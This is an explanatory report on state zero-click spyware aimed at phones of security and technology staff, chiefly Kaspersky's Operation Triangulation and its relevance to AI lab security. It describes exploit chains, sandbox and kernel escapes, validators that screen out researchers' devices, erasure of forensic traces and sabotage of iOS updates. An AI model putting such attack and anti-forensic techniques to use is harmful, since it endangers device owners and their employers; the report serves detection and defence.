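# State zero-click attacks on the phones of security and technology company staff

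## How a phone is taken over without a tap, and why staff are targeted

A zero-click attack compromises a device without any action by its user. Against a phone, it usually arrives as a message or a call, and the phone runs the attacker's code while processing it. The Israeli company NSO Group, which sells its Pegasus spyware only to governments, described such an attack on BlackBerry phones in a 2010 sales proposal. In *Exploit archaeology*, O'Cearbhaill and Marczak (2022) established from traces on victims' phones that NSO's customers were using other zero-click attacks against iPhones by July 2017. The attacks continue. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reports that someone hacked the rector of the University of Belgrade with Pegasus that year.

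Most of the known victims are journalists, activists and politicians, partly because of who looks for infections. Amnesty International and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had examined more than 1,000 devices by 2022, relying on the trust of civil-society groups, and found traces of Pegasus on hundreds of them. A company that finds spyware on its own employees' phones has less reason to publish. However, in June 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky disclosed Operation Triangulation, a zero-click campaign that had infected dozens of its employees' iPhones.

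### Files from strangers

Anyone with a phone's number can send it a photo or voice note, and the messaging app often opens the file to prepare a preview before anyone reads the message. On iPhones, a component called IMTranscoderAgent does this for iMessage, Apple's messaging service. On most Android phones, the Google Messages app transcribes incoming audio. Google Project Zero (2026), a team that looks for undisclosed flaws in widely used software, reports that a second process on Google's own Pixel 9 decodes the same audio, apparently to make messages searchable. WhatsApp discovered an attack in April 2019 that instead used the data exchanged to set up a video call, so it could work even if nobody answered.

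A media file contains lengths and positions that the decoder uses to rebuild the picture or sound, and the decoder has to check them. If a check is missing, a file with a false length can make the decoder write past the memory reserved for it and overwrite data that determines what the program does next. An attacker who builds the file carefully enough can then run their own instructions.

Many of the decoders that a stranger can reach have no real use in messaging. Both Android processes use every decoder on the phone, including one from Dolby for formats found mostly in films and television. Android phones have no encoder for those formats, so hardly any genuine message contains them. Yet Google Project Zero used the Dolby decoder as the entry point for a complete zero-click attack on the Pixel 9. The team warns that AI features of this kind could greatly increase the amount of code that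 strangers can reach.

### From a malformed file to an implant

Code running inside a decoder can do little by itself, because phone operating systems confine each app, and many parts of apps, to a sandbox that restricts which files, functions and other programs it may touch. The kernel, the core of the operating system, sits beneath the sandboxes and controls memory, hardware and all other programs. An attacker therefore needs an exploit chain, several exploits run in sequence, each defeating one layer of the phone's protection. The attacker usually runs code in the app first, then escapes the sandbox, takes control of the kernel, and bypasses the check that lets only approved programs run. The final step is to install the implant, the spying program itself, which receives commands from the attacker's command server and sends stolen data back there.

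NSO's customers used a chain called FORCEDENTRY against iPhones for most of 2021. The attackers first sent 25 small image files to crash the preview component, because iOS stopped reporting the crashes after that many. They then sent PDFs with names ending in .gif, which overflowed a buffer in Apple's decoder for JBIG2, an image-compression format. The attackers used long runs of JBIG2 commands to build a crude computer that could search the phone's memory and do arithmetic. This computer launched the sandbox escape. Beer and Groß (2022) analysed the escape from a captured sample and found that it used only logic errors, meaning that the software ran as written but was unsafe. Some of Apple's defences against memory corruption therefore did not apply.

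Once outside the sandbox, the exploit downloaded an encrypted second stage of about 250 kilobytes, which started Pegasus. Nobody had published an analysis of that stage by 2022, so the rest of the route is less clear, but the speed is well documented. On a French human rights lawyer's iPhone in February 2021, Amnesty International (2021) found that eleven seconds passed between the first request to the attacker's server and the first spyware process.

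*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) describes several chains from 2025 that combined three or more flaws. Google Project Zero needed two for the Pixel 9, the flaw in the Dolby decoder and another in a driver called BigWave that let the team move from the decoder's sandbox into the kernel. The Pixel 9 also lacked a filter, present on several other Android phones, that restricts the requests the decoder can make to the kernel. The team thinks this filter would have added at least a month of one person's work.

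After some weeks of preparation, the team found each flaw within two days of starting to look. The decoder exploit then took about eight person-weeks, and a basic version of the driver exploit took three weeks. Most people would be slower than this unusually practised team, but a government or a spyware company can hire people as good.

A working implant gives its operator free access to the phone. In a case that Citizen Lab investigated, Pegasus on a Serbian student activist's iPhone would have let its operator see notes, pictures and encrypted messages, and secretly use the microphone and camera, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Pegasus Zero-Click Exploit Infects Serbian Student Activist's iPhone*. Encryption doesn't protect messages from the implant, because the phone has to decrypt them to display them.

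### Gone at reboot, sent again

According to the Indian news site ThePrint, the version of Pegasus that researchers studied in 2016 survived iPhone restarts by exploiting a flaw in the part of iOS that runs JavaScript. By 2021, Amnesty International had evidence suggesting that NSO had given this up and that the implant now existed only in memory.

Attackers have good reason to keep an implant only in memory. An iPhone checks its system software each time it starts, so an implant that survives restarts needs a further exploit that works at every start, and it leaves a file in storage for investigators to find. An implant in memory avoids both problems. It disappears when the phone restarts, but an operator whose attack needs no cooperation from the victim can send it again. This fits forensic timelines in which attackers exploited one Moroccan journalist's phone repeatedly between February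 and April 2021, across several iOS releases, and an Azerbaijani journalist's for 17 months. Restarts are the obvious explanation for many of the new infections, though the logs do not prove that they were the reason for each one.

A restart removes the implant but does not fix the flaw. It also destroys the best evidence, because investigators can recover such an implant only from the memory of a phone that has not restarted since the infection.

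### Infected websites and adverts

The press also uses "without a click" for attacks that require the user to be browsing. Ofonagoro (2026), in *iPhone Spyware Can Strike Without a Click, Researchers Warn*, and AppleInsider's *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones without a single tap* (2026) both describe spyware that reaches iPhones through malicious adverts, and Ofonagoro also covers compromised websites. The user doesn't have to tap anything suspicious, because the exploit runs when the page or advert loads.

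By December 2026, infections were spreading fast enough that WhatsApp was logging out people with vulnerable versions of iOS, according to Arghire's *Telegram, WhatsApp Urge Users to Immediately Update Older iPhones* (2026). The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026) traces the infections to malicious websites and exploit kits (ready-made packages of exploits).

Attacks through a poisoned web page are not zero-click in the strict sense, because the user has to load the page. The operator must wait for the target to do so, whereas a message exploit requires only the target's number or account and can be sent at any time. A poisoned page may also infect bystanders, which raises the odds that somebody notices.

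The distinction between zero-click attacks and those that need a tap is not always clear. In network injection, which Amnesty's investigators found in Morocco, an attacker with equipment on the target's network redirects an ordinary web request to an exploit server. O'Cearbhaill and Marczak accept that this is technically zero-click but treat it separately, because the attacker needs a position on the network and so can't launch the attack from just anywhere in the world. They also found that several of NSO's zero-click exploits seemed to do little more than open a hidden browser and send it to an attacker's page, where a browser exploit completed the attack. A browser flaw can therefore be used in both kinds of attack.

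### Zero-days, n-days and who has them

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before its vendor has a fix, while an n-day is one they exploit after the fix exists, on devices that lack it. Pegasus has reached phones through both. Amnesty International (2023) found that on 23 August 2023 someone aimed an NSO zero-click exploit at the journalist Anand Mangnale, whose iPhone was running iOS 16.6, the newest release at the time, so he had no update to install. The Serbian activist's phone showed infection in December 2025 and January 2026, through an exploit that Citizen Lab believes Apple had already blocked by iOS 18.4.1, a version from April 2025. An update would have protected the activist from that exploit.

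O'Cearbhaill and Marczak estimated how long NSO's exploits left fully updated iPhones exposed, counting from the first known use against the newest iOS version until Apple's next release. They arrived at about 131 days for FORCEDENTRY in 2021 and 14 days for the exploit that NSO's customers used in the second half of 2020. For at least eight months before that, they could find no zero-click attack on up-to-date iPhones. The counts cover only one company's exploits on phones that happened to reach two organisations, so the true figures may well be higher.

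Sometimes a fix exists but the phone's owner cannot get it. Google Project Zero made the Dolby flaw public on 15 October 2025. Samsung shipped a fix on 12 November, but Pixel phones did not receive one until 5 January 2026. Even Pixel owners who installed every update therefore had a publicly known flaw on their phones for 82 days.

Some governments build their own exploit chains, and others buy them. Apple calls the bought kind mercenary spyware, meaning costly spyware that companies build and sell mainly to governments. *iPhone notification from Apple sparks concerns about 'mercenary spyware'* (Combs, 2026) notes that Apple describes it as often "associated with state actors". Charrier and colleagues at Google tracked 90 zero-days in 2025, 15 of them in mobile operating systems, and for the first time attributed more to spyware vendors than to state espionage groups. The Record's *Google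 says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* gives the split as 18 to 15, among the 42 that Google could attribute. That ranking could easily be wrong, because more than half of the 90 were unattributed.

Investigators who find traces of Pegasus can tell who sold it, but they have to work out who the customer was from other evidence, such as the choice of victims. Even the seller can be uncertain. According to Google's *The Proliferation of DarkSword*, several vendors and suspected state groups have used the same iPhone exploit chain in separate campaigns since at least November 2025, against targets in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. AppleInsider reported in November 2026 that criminals now use spyware of this grade too.

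### Why an intelligence service goes after employees

A government that spies on an employee is often interested in what the employer holds, whereas one that spies on an activist usually wants to know about the activist.

The best-known precedent involves computers, not phones. The Intercept's *How U.K. Spies Hacked a European Ally and Got Away With It* (2018), based on documents that Edward Snowden leaked, reports that in 2011 the British agency GCHQ lured three engineers at Belgacom, Belgium's largest telecommunications company, to a fake LinkedIn page, infected their computers and stole their keys to the secure parts of the network. The engineers mattered because they had access to a network that carried calls and data between Europe, the Middle East, Africa and South America. Belgacom's customers also included NATO and the main European institutions, and either the traffic or these customers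 could have been the motive. The company recognised the intrusion only in June 2013. Britain has never acknowledged the operation, and the forensic evidence that Belgian investigators gathered themselves pointed to Britain but was inconclusive.

Besides credentials, staff have unpublished research and knowledge about customers. Staff at a security company also know which attacks their products can detect, so an intelligence service that reads their messages may learn that they are about to expose one of its operations. Source code is valuable too. In 2025 China-linked spies used malware called BRICKSTORM to steal intellectual property from technology companies, and Charrier and colleagues think it may have included source code. The thieves could search that code for new zero-days in the companies' products, which would also put the companies' customers at risk.

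A phone holds passwords and private discussions, is often used to approve logins, and lies on the table during meetings. In late 2024 and early 2025, the security firm iVerify noticed odd crashes on a small number of phones whose owners worked in government, politics, technology and journalism. Klepper (2025) reported in *‘The world is in a mobile security crisis’* that the crashes may have come from a zero-click attack, but the attackers left nothing to identify them. "No one is watching the phones," said Rocky Cole, iVerify's chief operations officer. iVerify sells phone-monitoring software, which is a reason to discount his remark a little.

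### The hardened phone

Organisations with something to protect respond by hardening their employees' phones. They use management software that enforces a passcode and can wipe the device, install operating system updates within days of release, and limit the apps and features available. A strict employer may also require Lockdown Mode, an optional iPhone setting that disables features often used in attacks.

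This report tests the assumption that staff at a frontier AI lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, can safely use their phones to approve logins and discuss confidential matters. Any lab that allows this relies on the assumption, even if no one there has written it down. If it is wrong, the losses could include model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Hardening a phone clearly provides some protection. Prompt updates would have stopped the exploit that infected the Serbian activist's phone, and they are WhatsApp's remedy for the infections of December 2026. They could not have protected Mangnale. Management software offers little protection once an exploit chain has reached the kernel, because it relies on the operating system for information about the phone, and by then the attacker controls the operating system. A lab will therefore struggle to stop an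 attacker who can build or buy a zero-day chain and considers one of its employees worth the expense.

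## Operation Triangulation: the attack on Kaspersky employees

Someone infected dozens of iPhones belonging to Kaspersky employees. The traces go back to 2019, but Kaspersky did not notice the attack until the beginning of 2023. Its employees should have been harder to spy on than most people, because the company sells antivirus and network-monitoring software and its researchers track government hackers.

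After about half a year, Kaspersky's researchers had recovered Operation Triangulation's attack chain from the malicious attachment to the implant. They also obtained the implant's add-on modules. Their reports are by far the most complete public account of a zero-click attack on a company's staff, although nearly all the information comes from the company that was attacked.

### The victims

Eugene Kaspersky, the company's founder, announced the attack on 1 June 2023. According to Kaspersky's *A matter of triangulation* (2023), it infected several dozen iPhones belonging to senior employees in both middle and top management. Igor Kuznetsov, who headed one of the company's regional research teams, said in SC Media's *Russia accuses US, Apple of foul play while Kaspersky uncovers mobile malware* that the attackers had also targeted security researchers.

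The first infected devices Kaspersky knew of belonged to people at its Moscow headquarters. This was partly because investigators discovered the attack through odd traffic on the office Wi-Fi, so they could more easily miss a phone that rarely joined that network. By October 2023, the known victims also included staff in Europe and in the company's Middle East, Turkey and Africa region, according to Kaspersky's *Connecting the Dots* (2023).

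Kaspersky's *Operation Triangulation* (2023), the company's first technical report, dates the oldest traces of infection to 2019. Investigators had examined only employees' phones by then, so these traces almost certainly came from staff. The 2019 infections may have been on older phones than the ones staff carried in 2023, because an iPhone set up from an older one inherits its records with their original timestamps. The report's log extracts also show signs of infection in October 2021 and in March, June and September 2022. The campaign was still running on the day Kaspersky announced it, and the company saw no new infections afterwards.

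Little has been made public about victims outside Kaspersky. On 1 June, Kuznetsov had no information about any. Kaspersky then released a free tool for checking iPhone backups and set up an email address for anyone who wanted to contribute. By October, some people outside the company had confirmed infections, but Kaspersky did not say how many or in which countries. In IT Section's *Kaspersky expõe informações sobre malware que atacou iPhones* (2023), a Brazilian trade report, the head of the company's Latin American research team says the attack was recorded throughout Latin America. This passing remark deserves little weight without cases to support it. Russia's security service, the FSB, spoke of several thousand infected phones when it blamed American intelligence, but Computer Weekly's *Kaspersky opens up over spyware campaign targeting its staffers* notes that nobody had verified its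 claims.

### From an invisible message to control of the phone

Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023), three of the Kaspersky researchers who analysed the attack, describe the exploit chain step by step. Kaspersky had by then reported more than thirty zero-days that attackers were using against Adobe, Apple, Google and Microsoft products, and the three researchers called this chain "definitely the most sophisticated attack chain we have ever seen".

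The attack began with an iMessage that the recipient never saw, because the attackers had malformed it so that the phone showed no alert. The message carried a file of about 242 kilobytes, which the phone processed automatically. The attackers sent these messages from at least 40 Apple accounts, many with ordinary-looking addresses from free email services.

The file exploited a flaw, catalogued as CVE-2023-41990, in how Apple's software handled fonts. TrueType fonts contain small programs that fit the outlines of letters to the pixels of a screen. Since the early 1990s, Apple's software had accepted an undocumented instruction in those programs, called ADJUST, that no other company used. The flaw was in this instruction, and it let the attackers run their own code as the phone processed the attachment.

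To go further, the attackers had to take over the kernel. They first gained control of the JavaScript engine, which normally runs the scripts on web pages, by chaining together fragments of code already on the phone and adding several stages written in a language that Apple's apps use to filter data. The engine then ran an exploit of about 11,000 lines of JavaScript, which the attackers had scrambled until it was unreadable. Most of the code found and changed data in the memory of the engine and the kernel. The exploit worked on old and new iPhones, but on newer ones it also had to defeat pointer authentication, a check in which the processor verifies a signature on a memory address before using it.

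The script exploited CVE-2023-32434, an integer overflow in the kernel functions that map memory, to gain read and write access to the phone's entire physical memory. In an integer overflow, a number becomes too large for the space reserved for it and wraps round to a small one, so a check on its size can pass when it should fail. Kaspersky considered the vulnerability extremely powerful and trivially easy to exploit.

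Newer iPhones have one more barrier, the Page Protection Layer (PPL), which protects critical memory tables even from an attacker who can write to kernel memory. The attackers bypassed it with CVE-2023-38606, by writing to hardware registers that Apple's firmware does not use.

The script could now do anything on the phone, including start the spyware. Instead, the attackers used it to inject a program into one of the phone's messaging processes to erase traces of the exploit, and to open Safari invisibly and load a page from their own server. If the phone passed a check there, the page delivered another exploit, for CVE-2023-32435, a memory corruption flaw in Safari's browser engine, WebKit. That exploit then launched a new kernel exploit, which used the same two flaws as the JavaScript one, CVE-2023-32434 and CVE-2023-38606, but had almost no other code in common with it. The new kernel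 exploit obtained root, the highest level of privilege on the phone, and then ran the stages that load the spyware.

The most likely reason the attackers broke into a phone they already controlled is that they had joined two existing tools. Kaspersky found that they also had a platform for attacking iPhones through Safari, and they could hand the phone over to it by opening a hidden browser. Some of NSO's zero-click exploits worked in a similar way. The extra step also let the attackers inspect the phone before they sent anything more. It added little time, since in the logs the whole sequence, from the message to the first malicious activity, took between one and three minutes.

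| Flaw | Location | What the attackers gained | Fix for iOS 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-41990 | Font processing | Their own code running on the phone | 15.7.8, 24 July 2023 |
| CVE-2023-32434 | Kernel memory mapping | Read and write access to all physical memory | 15.7.7, 21 June 2023 |
| CVE-2023-38606 | Undocumented hardware registers | A way past the PPL | 15.7.8, 24 July 2023 |
| CVE-2023-32435 | WebKit | Their own code running in the hidden Safari | 15.7.7, 21 June 2023 |

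Apple (2023) credited three Kaspersky researchers with reporting the WebKit flaw in its June update, and a month later credited five with reporting the hardware bypass. *Connecting the Dots* counts five vulnerabilities, four of them zero-days. Two of the five defeated the processor's security features, so the fifth is probably the bypass of pointer authentication, for which Larin and colleagues give no CVE number. Kaspersky (2026) later found an updated version of the campaign's kernel exploit in Coruna, an exploit kit that other attackers have since used indiscriminately.

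### Checking for a researcher's phone

A phone had to pass two checks, run by programs Kaspersky calls validators, before it received the implant. Kaspersky believes these were meant to keep the exploits and the implant off researchers' test devices, because a researcher who captured a zero-day would report it to Apple and make it useless.

The JavaScript validator ran on the hidden web page. It did unusual calculations, such as taking the logarithm of −1, and checked for several browser features. It also drew a yellow triangle on a pink background and calculated a checksum from the pixels. Different graphics hardware and software draw the same shape with slightly different pixels, so the checksum helps to identify a device and may expose a computer imitating an iPhone. Kaspersky named the campaign after the triangle. The validator encrypted its findings and sent them to the command server,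 which then determined whether to send the Safari exploit.

The binary validator ran once the Safari stage had obtained root, so it had access to far more data. It listed the running processes, network interfaces and installed apps, and collected the username, phone number, Apple account and hardware identifier. It also checked for many kinds of jailbreak, a modification that removes Apple's restrictions and that researchers often use to study a phone's internals. To remove traces of the attack, it deleted crash logs and any record of messages from the attackers' 40 accounts. It also switched on personalised advertising, though Kaspersky doesn't explain why. The validator then sent its results to the command server, which sent back the implant.

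These precautions gave the attackers only limited protection. By the time the triangle appeared, they had already used three of their four zero-days on the phone and could only hope to erase the evidence. The checks also did not spare researchers, because an analyst's everyday iPhone has no jailbreak and looks like anyone else's. But the attackers had each victim's phone number and Apple account, so they could have excluded Kaspersky's staff if they had wanted to. With dozens of victims at one company, it is much more likely that the attackers chose them on purpose.

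### What TriangleDB could do

Kaspersky called the implant TriangleDB because its developers used database terms, calling a file a "record", a directory a "table" and a running process a "schema". Kaspersky's *Dissecting TriangleDB, a Triangulation spyware implant* lists 24 commands, which let an operator browse, copy, change and delete files, stop processes, and watch a folder so that new files were uploaded to the command server as they appeared. The operator could also restrict these uploads to Wi-Fi.

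Two of the commands could do serious harm without further software. One waited until the owner unlocked the phone and then copied the keychain, where iOS stores passwords, certificates and cryptographic keys. The other reported the phone's position, altitude, speed and direction of travel, by default only while the screen was off.

On a newly infected phone, the operators first retrieved copies of crash logs and databases that might contain traces of the attack, including the Apple account that had sent the message. They then deleted the originals from the phone, in addition to the traces that the binary validator had already removed.

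They then loaded modules for particular kinds of data:

- **Microphone.** This module recorded for three hours by default, provided that the battery was more than 10% charged. An operator could set it to stop when the screen came on or when someone was capturing the phone's system logs, as an investigator might.
- **Passwords.** A separate module copied the keychain, although TriangleDB could already do so. Kaspersky could not explain the duplication.
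- **Messages and photos.** A family of modules searched the databases in which iPhone apps keep their data. They took text messages and chats from WhatsApp and Telegram, along with records of which apps the owner used. From the photo library they took the estimated age and sex of the people in each picture, and any text that the phone had recognised in it.
- **Location.** This module used GPS and also the identifiers of nearby mobile phone masts, which give a rough position when GPS is unavailable.

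TriangleDB and its modules ran only in memory and did not survive a restart. If the phone stayed on, the implant deleted itself after 30 days unless the operators extended that period. The operators also tried to keep phones open to reinfection. Kaspersky found code that altered a system settings file so that iOS updates failed with an error message. It advised victims to reset the phone to factory settings and install the latest iOS at once, without restoring the old data.

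Some of this software seems to be much older than the earliest known infection. The modules that search databases contain separate code for iOS versions below 8.0, which were in wide use before 2015, and TriangleDB can read keychain formats going back to iOS 4. This suggests that the developer had been working on iPhones for many years by 2019. The operation itself may be newer than the code, because developers reuse code, and much of the keychain module came from a publicly available project. TriangleDB and the binary validator also contain parts written for Macs, although by October 2023 Kaspersky had found no trace of the campaign on a Mac.

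### Which iPhones and what kind of file

Accounts of Triangulation differ on which versions of iOS were vulnerable. The first technical report gives iOS 15.7 as the latest version Kaspersky had seen successfully attacked. Larin and colleagues write that the attackers designed the chain for versions up to 16.2. A press release published the same day as their article gives the range as "up to iOS 16.6" (Kaspersky, 2023).

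All three figures can be right, because they measure different things. The press release covers only the hardware bypass, which Apple closed in iOS 16.6. The attackers needed a way into the phone before they could use the bypass, and the iMessage route closed earlier, when Apple fixed the font flaw. NIST's *CVE-2023-41990* (2023), the official US record of that flaw, lists it as fixed in iOS 16.3. So 16.2 is the limit for the complete zero-click chain, and 15.7 is the newest version on which Kaspersky had caught it working.

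The date of that fix seems to conflict with *Connecting the Dots*, which says Apple patched all four zero-days after Kaspersky reported them. Apple released iOS 16.3 in January 2023, around when Kaspersky first noticed the suspicious traffic and almost certainly before it had captured the attachment. Apple may have fixed the vulnerability in iOS 16 without knowing that anyone was exploiting it, then fixed it in iOS 15 in July, after the report. In that case, an employee who installed iOS 16.3 on release would have been safe from this particular message. But an infected phone might have failed to install the update, which could be one reason the attackers were still succeeding against iOS 15.7 months after iOS 16 came out.

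Some accounts call the attachment a PDF, while Kaspersky identified it as a .watchface file, the format for sharing Apple Watch face designs. The investigators worked this out from the binary validator, which searched the phone's message database for attachments of that type to delete the traces, and they later captured the file itself. The two descriptions are compatible because a .watchface file is essentially a ZIP archive and can contain a PDF, which can in turn contain its own fonts.

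### What the attack cost Kaspersky

In the announcement of 1 June, Eugene Kaspersky said that the company was operating normally, that "business processes and user data are not affected", and that it had neutralised the threat. The company has not reported that the attackers moved from the phones into its servers or products, and his statement may well be accurate on the points it covers.

Eugene Kaspersky's statement covers only the company's operations and customers, not what the attackers learned from the phones. The company's investigators assumed that the attackers were listening through the microphones and reading emails and chats, so they met in person with their phones in flight mode, and sometimes put the phones in bags that block radio signals. Kaspersky made the statement before his researchers had finished analysing the implant, and they published their description of its modules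 only in October. That description covers what the modules could steal, but not what they took from any employee.

The founder was also "confident that Kaspersky was not the main target", but gave no evidence for it. Kaspersky's *Operation Triangulation* page makes the weaker claim that the company was not the only target, and cites the complexity of the attack as the reason. This is plausible, since few attackers would build something so expensive for a single company, and others have since confirmed infections. Neither point shows that Kaspersky was not the main target, and a security company has an obvious interest in presenting itself as one victim among many. Testing the founder's claim would require knowing how many people the attackers infected outside the company and who those people were, but Kaspersky has published neither. Knowing the attackers' identity would also help, but MITRE,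 an American non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of hacking campaigns, still lists them as "unidentified actors".

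## How Kaspersky detected and recovered the attack

Kaspersky monitored traffic on a separate Wi-Fi network for mobile devices at its Moscow headquarters. In early 2023, its log-analysis software, KUMA, flagged unusual connections from several iPhones. Kaspersky sells KUMA, so it has an incentive to credit the product. Investigators then took about six months to recover the attack, and several of their first attempts failed.

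### A pattern in encrypted traffic

The phones encrypted what they sent, so the investigators could see which servers a phone contacted, when, and how much data it exchanged, but not what the data was. In its October 2023 account of the investigation, Kaspersky describes a sequence that kept recurring:

1. The phone contacted Apple's iMessage servers and downloaded something that could have been an attachment.
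2. It exchanged data with a server called backuprabbit.com for less than a minute.
3. It held a longer session with one of five other servers, which had names such as snoweeanalytics.com and topographyupdates.com.
4. When the phone restarted, all of this stopped.

iPhones download attachments from Apple all day, so the first step meant nothing by itself. What stood out was that several phones contacted the same unfamiliar servers straight afterwards, in the same order. If one phone had done this once, an analyst could easily have taken it for an app loading adverts.

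The download size to use when searching old network logs is 242 kilobytes, from Kaspersky's first technical report, rather than the few kilobytes given in the October account. Kaspersky also published 15 of the attackers' domain names in the technical report so that other organisations could run the same search. Igor Kuznetsov told SC Media that the researchers first suspected Pegasus, but found that the attack had nothing in common with it except the zero-click delivery.

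### What the backups contained

The investigators collected phones from around the office, hoping to copy each one's entire storage. iOS doesn't allow this, so forensic software has to exploit a flaw in the phone, as an attacker would. The software available at the time relied on checkra1n and similar exploits, which did not work on modern processors running iOS 15 or 16, so the investigators could see far less of these phones than the attackers could.

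The team turned to backups, which Apple's iTunes program makes so that an owner can restore a phone. *Systematic Evaluation of Forensic Data Acquisition using Smartphone Local Backup* (Geus, Ottmann and Freiling, 2023) describes local backups as "one rather generic way" to get data from increasingly secure phones. A backup holds some of the owner's files and some of the system's databases, but not the phone's working memory, where the implant ran.

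Kaspersky read the backups with the Mobile Verification Toolkit (MVT), Amnesty International's free software for finding traces of spyware. MVT sorts file timestamps and entries from various databases into a single timeline. According to its documentation, some records are available from a backup only if the owner encrypted it.

Kaspersky's team checked the folders where iMessage keeps attachments, because Citizen Lab had found the FORCEDENTRY exploit there in 2021. The team found no exploit in those folders and no spyware program anywhere else in the backups. It then searched the timelines for events that recurred at the times of the suspicious connections.

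Kaspersky found records of network use by a process called BackupAgent, which Apple had retired years earlier and which should not have been running. Its replacement, BackupAgent2, is harmless, so the exact name matters. In an example from 13 September 2022, the process that transfers iMessage attachments used the network at 10:04:11. An attachment folder changed at 10:04:54 and was empty afterwards, and BackupAgent used the network at 10:05:14. An empty folder with a recent modification time usually means that a file arrived and was then deleted.

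Kaspersky considered the BackupAgent record its most reliable sign of infection. Weaker signs included failed iOS updates and changes to certain settings files within minutes of unusual network use. The BackupAgent record survived because the attackers, who cleaned up other traces, overlooked the phone's tally of how much data each process used. They could use another process name in their next version, so the record is good for finding old infections from this campaign but much less useful against new ones. Nobody can say how many infections it misses, because a phone whose records the attackers had cleaned properly would look like one they had never infected.

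The team built the check into a program, triangle_check, and used it on colleagues' backups. It released the program publicly on 2 June 2023, the day after disclosing the attack. Kaspersky's *In search of the Triangulation* explains the program's three results: "DETECTED" for a specific sign, "SUSPICION" for a combination of weaker signs, and otherwise a message that it found no traces. The program reads only iTunes backups and checks only for Triangulation.

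Kaspersky had a first version of this check before it tried to capture the attack, but other victims could not use it because it had not been published. Publishing it then would have warned the attackers, which the team was trying hard to avoid. The team discussed the case only in person for the same reason.

### Catching the next infection

The backups showed which phones the attackers had infected, but not how. To learn how, the team needed the attachment, but the attackers deleted it each time, so the team had to wait for them to send another.

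Kaspersky first tried to capture the attackers' messages with a spare Mac mini. Several targeted employees logged in to it with their Apple accounts so that it would also receive their iMessages, and a script from Google Project Zero recorded incoming messages. The attackers soon infected one of these employees' phones, but the Mac recorded no message at that time. Kaspersky did not know why. iMessage encrypts the key to an attachment for a particular device, so the attackers may have sent the message only to the phone.

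Next, the team tried to read the traffic between the phones and the attackers' servers. It took several previously infected iPhones and installed a VPN that sent all their traffic through its own Linux server. It also installed a certificate that made the phones trust this server, which could then decrypt the traffic, copy or change it, and pass it on. A Telegram bot alerted the team whenever one of the phones became infected. The team still could not read iMessage traffic, because iOS accepts only Apple's own certificates for it, but the connections to the attackers' servers had no such protection.

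At the next infection, the team captured the JavaScript validator, the script that checked whether a phone might belong to a researcher. The team could not read the server's reply because the validator added its own layer of encryption. The script generated a random private key on the phone and never sent it anywhere, so watching the traffic was not enough to decrypt the reply.

But the validator script reached the phone through Kaspersky's server, which could alter it on the way. The team replaced the instruction that generated a random key with one that used a key they had chosen. When the attackers next infected a phone, the altered script ran as usual, and Kaspersky could read the reply. This gave the team the Safari and kernel exploits and the binary validator, whose clean-up routine showed that the attachment was a watch face.

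The researchers needed a different method to get the attachment. When someone sends a file by iMessage, their device encrypts it with a random key, uploads it to iCloud, and sends the recipient a link and the key. The researchers discovered that iOS did not require Apple's own certificates for these iCloud downloads, so they could copy the encrypted file. But the key came through iMessage, which they couldn't read. If the attack succeeded, the attackers would delete the evidence from the phone.

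Kaspersky's team changed a few bytes of the encrypted attachment as it passed through the server. The phone could not complete the download, so the exploit never ran and the key stayed in the phone's message database. The team then backed up the phone, extracted the key from the backup and decrypted the attachment.

To get the implant, Kaspersky stopped the binary validator from encrypting its data. The phone then sent its report unencrypted to Kaspersky's server, which carried out the encrypted exchange with the attackers itself, using a key Kaspersky knew. To get the modules, the team replaced the attackers' public key inside the implant with its own. It could then decrypt the implant's messages, save a copy, and encrypt them again with the attackers' key before sending them on. The code that made these changes grew from 30 lines to about 400.

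The attackers seem not to have noticed the VPN. Their binary validator reported each phone's network interfaces, a list that would normally include a VPN, but they still sent the implant.

Each new trap needed a new infection, so by Kaspersky's account the attackers had to reinfect phones at least five times. These repeated infections are the main reason Kaspersky recovered so much more than the investigators of FORCEDENTRY did. Those investigators had the malicious attachment, but Kaspersky notes that the server that supplied the next stage was no longer accessible when they analysed it.

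### Would it work for a phone at home?

If an employee of an AI lab worked from home and used mobile data, an attack like Triangulation would produce the same pattern of connections, but the employer would have no record of them.

Kaspersky's own evidence appears to include traffic that bypassed the office network. In the example from September 2022, the phone's records show that BackupAgent received about 734 kilobytes and sent about 288 over the mobile network, assuming the figures are in bytes. Kaspersky could discover this traffic only later, from a backup. The entry for Wi-Fi is zero, but that does not prove the phone was away from Wi-Fi, because the forensics blog mac4n6 found that this database does not record Wi-Fi traffic.

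An employer could record traffic from staff phones wherever they are by sending it all through its own VPN, as Kaspersky did with a few phones. An attacker with full control of a phone might be able to bypass the VPN, although the Triangulation attackers did not. Employees may also object, especially if they use the phone privately. Somebody would still have to recognise the pattern in the traffic. Kaspersky had dozens of infected phones to compare, but an attacker who needed only two or three people would leave far less to notice.

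An employee can make a backup at home, and it will hold traces of infections that happened on any network, sometimes even on the owner's previous phone. Making the backup can take several hours, and it contains private messages that many people would not want to give their employer. Employees could check their backups themselves, but they would need to know what to look for. Nobody outside the attackers' circle is known to have connected BackupAgent with spyware before 2023. Kaspersky made the connection by using the network logs to work out which minutes of the timeline to examine. A lab that regularly collected backups but had no such logs would probably not have recognised the evidence in them.

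Kaspersky's method of capturing the exploit depends on the attacker infecting a phone again. An attacker who copies the passwords from a phone once and never returns may leave a trace in a backup, but investigators have no second chance to capture the exploit. The method also required employees to keep using phones that the team expected the attackers to reinfect, and to accept the eavesdropping that this involved. A lab with valuable secrets might reasonably replace the phones at once, and so never find out how the attackers got in.

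The shortage of specialists is easier to deal with. Noticing the attack took network logs, free software and a persistent analyst, and many technology companies have all three. Recovering the attack was much harder, so Kaspersky formed a task force from several teams to do the technical analysis. A lab without such people could bring in outside researchers if it called them while the attackers were still active.

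### Years without an alarm

The campaign went undetected for at least three years and perhaps four, from the oldest traces in 2019 to the first alert. Patrick Wardle, a former US National Security Agency employee who now runs a foundation for Apple security tools, suggested five years. *U.S. intelligence hacked thousands of iPhones belonging to Russians and diplomats* (Turton and Rudnitsky, 2023), a report on a Russian accusation, quotes his estimate, but it is longer than Kaspersky's dates allow.

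Because every restart removed the implant, the attackers probably had access for a series of shorter periods rather than for all of that time. Kaspersky has not published the total length of these periods for any employee.

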